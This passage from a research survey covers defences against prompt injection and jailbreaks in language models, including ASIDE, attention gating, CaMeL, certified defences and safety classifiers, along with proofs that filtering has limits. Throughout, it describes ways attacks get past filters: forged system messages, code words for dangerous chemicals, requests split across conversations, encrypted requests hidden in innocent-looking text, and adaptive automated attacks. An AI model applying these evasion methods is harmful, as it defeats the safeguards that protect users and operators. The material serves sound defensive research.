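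| Forged system message, ordinary tokens | 66.6% | 63.2% | 0.0% |

ASIDE stopped almost every attack in this test but lowered accuracy by 11 points. With segment embeddings, removing the reserved ids raised the success rate of a forged system message from 20.6% to 63.2% but lowered that of a forged user turn from 26.0% to 2.0%. Operators therefore can't assume that two defences will work better together, and need to test the combination they plan to use.

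ASIDE can also lower performance by much more than 11 points. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted it to GPT-OSS-20B, a model that can reason and use tools. The adapted model mostly lost the ability to call tools and completed only 10% of AgentDojo tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, its accuracy was normal when the prompt contained only the question, but fell from 68.3% to 52.1% when the prompt began with five worked examples. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the training data was too narrow because it consisted of single requests. Three of ASIDE's developers also worked on this study, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the results.

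Their own method leaves the embeddings alone and changes how much attention the model pays to each source. Attention layers contain many parallel units called heads. Suppose a head would normally give token $j$ a score $s_j$. The new attention weight is

$$a_j=\frac{\gamma_j\,e^{s_j}}{\sum_k\gamma_k\,e^{s_k}},$$

where the gate $\gamma_j$ is a learned number between 0 and 1 that depends on whether the token is trusted, untrusted or part of the template. If a trusted and an untrusted token have equal scores and their gates are 1 and 0.1, their shares of attention change from 50% each to about 91% and 9%. Every head has its own gates, so some can ignore a web page's instructions while others still read its contents. GPT-OSS-20B needs only 18,432 such numbers, and training leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

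Shilov and colleagues then trained models to write successful injections. The best of these attackers succeeded 97% of the time against the original GPT-OSS-20B, 85% against a version with a leading fine-tuning defence, and 10% against the version with gates. The 10% came from an attacker trained against another version, while the one trained directly against the gated model reached only 3%. That attacker had few early successes to learn from, so 10% may underestimate what a better-trained attacker could do.

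An attacker with access to the weights could still break the gated model. An automated search reached 50% success on AgentDojo after about $6\times10^{16}$ calculations per case, roughly three times as many as for the undefended model. A current data centre chip, running at a realistic $4\times10^{14}$ calculations a second, would finish each case in two and a half minutes. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) reports that another design based on the source of text cut the success of two such searches by more than a factor of ten. Each search stopped after 2,000 steps, and a longer one might do better.

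The gates preserved accuracy on most ordinary tests but made the models worse at some other tasks. On AgentDyn, a harder test for agents, Llama-3.3-70B completed 18.3% of tasks with gates, compared with 33.7% before. A model that attends less to an injection is also less likely to report it. With gates, GPT-OSS-20B became worse at warning users that an email contained planted instructions, and its detection rate fell from 11.0% to 3.1%.

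All these designs depend on correct labels. If a user pastes a web page into a message and the software labels the whole message as trusted, the page's instructions get the same treatment as the user's.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL uses two models and an ordinary program that runs between them. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts information from it, but can't call tools. The program, called an interpreter, carries out the plan. CaMeL therefore doesn't rely on one model to treat instructions and data differently.

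Suppose a user asks an agent to send an invoice to the address in Dana's latest email. The privileged model writes a plan with three steps: find the email, extract the address and send the invoice. If the email also contains an instruction to delete the user's files, that instruction may affect the quarantined model's output, but the plan has no step for deleting files and the privileged model never reads the email. The plan $P(q)$ depends only on the user's request $q$, so changing the untrusted data cannot change the plan. If the plan contains a condition, the data can still affect which branch runs.

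The attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the tool, the values and their labels against a policy, then allows or blocks the call. In the example, a policy could block sending the invoice because the address came from an email, or because the recipient isn't allowed to read the invoice. But the user asked for the address from that email, so a strict policy would also block the legitimate request. The protection depends on how well the policies are written.

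According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo while completing a similar share of tasks. CaMeL's guarantee about data is weaker than its guarantee about the plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that it is hard to prove where information can flow in a Python program before it runs, partly because errors can change which step runs next. If untrusted data can cause an error, an attacker may be able to influence the program's path without supplying any instruction.

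Separating the plan from the data can also make an agent less useful. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) found that defences built around the model held up better against adaptive attacks than defences built into it, but agents using them completed very few ordinary tasks on AgentDyn. Some tasks require an agent to follow outside instructions. A user might ask it to install a program by following the steps on a website, and the agent can't plan those steps before reading the page.

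An attacker can also cause harm without changing the plan or sending data to the wrong person. If a user asks for a summary of product reviews, a fake review can make the summary misleading. Every tool call would be one the user wanted, and the labels would correctly show where the false claim came from.

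## Guarantees about what text means

A record of where text came from doesn't help when the harmful request comes from the user, because the model is supposed to follow the user's instructions. The operator then has to judge what the text means. To guarantee safety, a filter would have to catch every input with a forbidden meaning, however the user phrased it, while letting harmless inputs through.

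### Longer lists

Suppose a forbidden request has 20 words, and each word could be any of eight synonyms. The number of versions is

$$8^{20}=2^{60}\approx1.15\times10^{18},$$

or about 1.15 quintillion. A program that compared a message with a billion of them each second would take more than 36 years to finish. But the operator doesn't have to list whole sentences. A pattern that stores the eight options for each position has only 160 entries and can check a message in 20 steps. The pattern's real weakness is that it covers only those words in that order, so a ninth synonym or a rearranged sentence gets past it.

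The operator could add synonyms of the synonyms, but the list then fills up with harmless words. If each word has eight neighbours, up to 8 words lie within one step of it, 64 within two and 456 within three. Meaning also drifts with each step, so "clever" is only two steps from "shiny" because "bright" is a neighbour of both. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that SAFER, an earlier defence that linked words in a similar way, connected many unrelated words. Gaining some robustness cut SAFER's accuracy on unaltered text from 96% to 82%.

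### Proofs that cover small changes

Some defences have a mathematical proof, called a certificate, that no attack of a specified type and size can change the filter's decision. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) contrasts these certified defences with empirical ones, which have withstood only the attacks people have tried.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) obtains a certificate for word substitutions by tracking the range of every number in the network. Suppose that, across the eight options for a word, one number in the embedding lies between 0.2 and 0.5, and the next layer computes $1-2x$. The result then lies between 0 and 0.6. The program carries such ranges through to the final scores. If the score for "harmful" stays above the score for "safe" over the whole range, this single calculation proves that all 1.15 quintillion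 versions get the same label.

The ranges are often too wide to be useful, because the program treats related numbers as if they could vary separately. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, it puts $x-x$ between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. This error grows exponentially with the number of layers, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that the method gave no usable result for BERT. The guarantee also covers only whether predictions stay the same. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) specifies that a classifier should keep its prediction when someone substitutes characters or synonyms. If the classifier wrongly labels the original request as safe, the guarantee means that it will also label the altered versions as safe.

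Randomized smoothing avoids tracking ranges. It runs a classifier on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote. The version in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) keeps a random sample of $k$ of the $N$ tokens that carry a message's meaning. If an attacker has changed $r$ of those tokens, the chance that a sample contains none of the changes is

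$$\binom{N-r}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

For a 100-token message and samples of 10 tokens, the chance that a sample contains no changed tokens is 52% after six changes and 47% after seven. A classifier that is always right about unchanged samples would therefore still get the majority vote right after six changes, but might get it wrong after seven. With samples of 50 tokens, even one changed token appears in half of the samples. Smaller samples tolerate more changes but make it harder for the classifier to tell what the message means.

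SmoothLLM applies the same idea to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something it was trained to refuse. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the model on every copy and takes a majority vote on the answers. Its original proof assumed that an attack always fails once at least $k$ characters of its added text have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this assumption by allowing the attack to still succeed with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

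The vote can improve or worsen the odds of stopping an attack. If the changes have an 80% chance of breaking the attack in each of ten copies, at least five copies are safe 99.4% of the time. If that chance is only 30%, at least five are safe 15% of the time.

### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proved a simpler guarantee for text that an attacker adds to a harmful request, such as the string of apparent nonsense that some jailbreaks put at the end. The erase-and-check procedure removes up to $d$ tokens from the end of the prompt, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

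Let $h(P)$ be 1 if the filter flags prompt $P$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $EC$ be the same for the whole procedure. For any collection of harmful prompts and any added text $\alpha$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[EC(P+\alpha)\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[h(P)\big]\qquad\text{whenever }|\alpha|\le d.$$

Removing $|\alpha|$ tokens leaves exactly $P$, so if the filter flags $P$, the procedure blocks the attack. The procedure therefore catches at least as many attacks as the filter catches original requests.

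Suppose an attacker adds six tokens and $d$ is 10. The procedure checks 11 versions, and the one with six tokens removed is the original request. These 11 checks cover all of the roughly $10^{27}$ possible six-token endings from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

Kumar and colleagues could therefore compute the certified detection rate without running any attacks. It was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier they trained for the job. They measured the 100% rate on only 120 requests from the same collection as the training examples, so it doesn't guarantee perfect detection of other requests.

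The number of prompt versions to check depends on where the attacker can add tokens. The table shows this number for a 100-token prompt with up to six added tokens.

| Position of the added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 586 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 1.27 billion |

In tests on much shorter prompts, averaging about 14 tokens, checking for two scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds and checking for six took 28 seconds. Each extra check also adds a chance of a false alarm. If every check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 7 checks would wrongly block 0.7% of harmless prompts and 586 would block 44%. Real false alarms often fall on the same prompts, and Kumar and colleagues reduced them by including shortened harmless prompts in the training data. Their small classifier still accepted about 98% of harmless prompts when it checked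 for a block of up to 30 tokens.

### Why paraphrases fall outside the proofs

Each certificate covers a precise set of changes.

| Certificate | Changes it covers |
|---|---|
| Word substitution | Swapping words for others on a fixed list, in the same positions |
| Smoothing over tokens | Changing at most a certain number of tokens |
| SmoothLLM | Adding text that stops working when enough of its characters change |
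| Erase-and-check | Adding at most $d$ tokens to an otherwise unaltered request |

A paraphrase can change most of the words, their number and their order. Erase-and-check can't undo this, because deleting words can't turn "describe the way to" back into "explain how to". The underlying filter may still recognise the new wording, but that depends on its ordinary accuracy, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Kumar and colleagues left changes to the request itself for future research.

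*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested such defences on 100 fluent jailbreaks, including role-play and rephrased requests. On average across six open models, the attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time with no defence and 15.2% with SmoothLLM. With erase-and-check, the rate was 13.2%, whether it removed up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Removing more text didn't help because the harmful meaning ran through the whole prompt.

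The averages come mostly from two models, since the other four refused every request even without a defence. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise or side effects of the test setup. For example, DeepSeek-R1's attack success rate rose from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check, although a filter that only blocks prompts can't make a model more likely to comply. Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM is more plausible, because SmoothLLM changes the text the model receives, but Pratap and colleagues compared 30 combinations of model and defence without adjusting for the number of tests.

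### Classifiers that judge meaning

A classifier trained on examples can recognise a paraphrase that no list contains, and the best ones now make few mistakes on familiar kinds of text. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) compared a general model not trained for the task with a classifier tuned for it, on 238 harmless and 369 harmful prompts. The general model wrongly flagged 35.7% of the harmless prompts and missed 15.4% of the harmful ones. The tuned classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% and missed 1.6%.

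Much of the improvement came from using more than individual words to classify prompts. The general model gave prompts with sensitive keywords a probability of harm above 88%, even when they were neutral questions. The tuned classifier gave neutral questions a probability of 0.3% and attacks 99.2%.

Even a false alarm rate of 0.4% is high for a busy service. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, a million messages include 100 harmful ones. At these rates, the tuned classifier would catch about 98 of them and block about 4,200 harmless messages. Its false alarm rate is also uncertain, because it comes from a single mistake in 238 prompts.

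*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower rate for a system that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, or 500 in a million, during a month of trials on real traffic.

The system first uses a linear probe to score Claude's internal vectors as the model writes its answer. If that score is high enough, as it was for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier scores the conversation and the system combines the two scores. The classifier evaluates the question and answer together because attackers had got past an earlier system by setting up a code in the question. In one such attack, the model called dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so the answer seemed harmless on its own.

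In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one attack on the new system that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions, and none that worked on all eight. At the earlier system's rate, that many attempts would have produced about four serious attacks, so the improvement could be partly luck. Experts outside the main testing programme had also broken the preceding version on every question, using automated tools and considerable effort.

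### When the attacker adapts

A defence can have a low error rate on a fixed set of prompts and still fail against someone who keeps revising their attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks revised in this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their programs generated inputs, scored the results and used the best ones to write the next attempts. More than 500 people also competed to break some of the defences.

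The attack success rates originally reported for most of the 12 defences were near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Attacks on four prompt injection detectors succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. The researchers also attacked StruQ, Chen and colleagues' defence, and succeeded in every case they tried.

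On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans because hundreds of people could each try a different idea, and only one had to work.

Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections didn't look harmful. One resembled a company instruction for staff to delete a temporary file after rescheduling a meeting. A real instruction could use the same words, so a detector that checks only the text must either miss the attack or block real instructions too. Labelling the text with its author would help more than interpreting its meaning better.

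These attackers had advantages that a real one might lack. The automated search had plenty of computing power and received each detector's confidence score after every attempt, which a real service could hide. The detectors were mostly small classifiers, and the study didn't include Anthropic's system. The study still shows that low error rates on old attacks are weak evidence of safety, though not that every classifier will fail. Surviving a serious attempt to break the defence is better evidence.

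### Hiding a request in code

Two groups of researchers have argued that no filter can close all of these gaps, though better classifiers might close some. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) begin with Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, which implies that no procedure can determine for every computer program whether its behaviour is of a forbidden kind. For example, a program might first run another program $Q$, then do something harmful only if $Q$ finishes. A perfect filter would have to determine whether $Q$ ever finishes, which no method can do for every $Q$.

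The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. It also rules out only a filter that is right about every program. An operator can still block any program the filter can't verify, though this also blocks many harmless ones.

Their second argument applies to texts of limited length. It has three premises:

1. If a text is forbidden, any encoded version that the user can decode is forbidden too.
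2. The model can apply any encoding the user describes.
3. The filter sees only the model's answer and doesn't know which encodings the user can decode.

For any permitted text, such as "the sky is blue", and any forbidden text, some encoding swaps the two and leaves all other texts unchanged. If the user asked for that encoding, "the sky is blue" would stand for the forbidden text, so the filter must forbid it. The same reasoning applies to every permitted text, so the filter must forbid everything or permit everything.

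The proof is valid, but it relies on strong assumptions. Someone who can describe how to swap one particular text for another must already have the forbidden text. A real attacker hasn't read the answer, so they need a general code that will work on it, and they have to explain that code to the model. A filter that checks the question as well as the answer can look for this explanation, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result doesn't cover such a filter.

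Codes can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that split up a request and disguised the answer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The second premise is therefore only partly true of that model. However, a model that can run code could apply a complicated encoding without mistakes.

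Attackers can also split a forbidden task into harmless parts, ask for each in a separate conversation and put the answers together themselves. Glukhov and colleagues call these requests mosaic prompts. Even if a filter permitted only the answers "yes" and "no", a user could ask for a forbidden text one bit at a time, which would take 8,000 conversations for 1,000 characters at eight bits each. An operator who looked at all of the user's conversations together would be much more likely to detect this than a filter that looked at only one.

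In tests by Pratap and colleagues, a milder form of this attack, spread over four turns of one conversation, succeeded 42% of the time on average. It succeeded 76% of the time against DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single-message attack. A monitor that read the whole conversation after each turn detected only 12% of the successful attacks and raised an alarm in 15% of the conversations where no attack succeeded.

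### Puzzles that take too long to solve

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, give a proof for filters that read the prompt. It uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve, even for someone with many computers. The classic puzzle asks for

$$f(n,r)=r^{2^t}\bmod n,$$

the remainder after dividing $r^{2^t}$ by $n$, where $n$ is the product of two secret prime numbers. Take $n=5\times11=55$, $r=2$ and $t=10$. The solver squares 2 ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 55 each time, and gets 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and finally 16.

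The person who made the puzzle knows the primes, so they can replace the exponent $2^{10}=1024$ with its remainder after division by $(5-1)(11-1)=40$, which is 24, and $2^{24}$ leaves the same remainder, 16. This saves little work here, but if $t$ is a billion and $n$ has hundreds of digits, the solver must do a billion squarings one after another, while the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications.

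The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's answer as the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in ordinary text. Suppose a program writes innocent prompts by choosing each word at random from eight equally likely options. Each choice uses three random bits, so a 20-word prompt uses 60. The attacker replaces these with bits of the hidden message, which also look random, so the prompt looks like any other the program might write. The same method works for a real puzzle, but the prompt must be much longer.

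The theorem has four premises:

1. There are many possible innocent prompts, and the filter must accept nearly all of them.
2. Time-lock puzzles exist.
3. The filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internal workings when it checks a prompt.
4. The model recovers the hidden bits, solves the puzzle and follows the decrypted request.

The filter therefore can't distinguish the attacker's prompts from innocent ones. Otherwise, it could detect the hidden message without spending the time required to solve the puzzle.

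Cryptographers widely accept the second premise, although nobody has proved it. The fourth is much less realistic. Ball and colleagues prove only that a model with this behaviour can exist, and they acknowledge that the behaviour may be contrived. A standard language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a billion squarings would require an enormously long answer or an outside tool, and an operator could notice either.

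The researchers reply that attacks which first seemed artificial have later caused real damage. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, which exploited a weakness people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. This is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it doesn't show how often a filter for an ordinary model will fail.

An operator might try to avoid the third premise by using a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the operator could then use the filter in place of the model, and would still need to make sure the filter was safe. For example, a second copy of the same model could solve the puzzle but might also obey the request inside it.

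A probe on the model's internal vectors avoids the speed limit with less computation, because it can read those vectors after the model has done the slow calculation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The theorem covers only filters outside the model, so it doesn't rule out such a probe, but it also doesn't guarantee that the probe would recognise the decrypted request as harmful.

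### Checking answers and actions

Ball and colleagues proved a similar result for filters that read the model's answer, and it holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the theorem and makes clear that the filter reads both the prompt and the answer, so its failure doesn't come from missing context. The theorem assumes that the harm is very hard to recognise, as it might be in a long business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. A filter is easy to build if it only has to catch harm that is obvious in the answer.

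*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a filter that searched each answer for a fixed list of secrets, such as passwords. None leaked in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the study eventually failed. The filter didn't depend on how an attacker phrased a request, because it only searched the answer for a few known strings. A simple search of this kind would still miss a password written backwards or in code, so it guarantees only that the exact string never appears.

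Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls. Like CaMeL's policies, these restrict what a model can do instead of judging what it reads or writes. If an agent's payment software accepts only ten approved accounts, no wording or encoding can make the agent pay an eleventh, although an attacker could still make it pay the wrong one of the ten.
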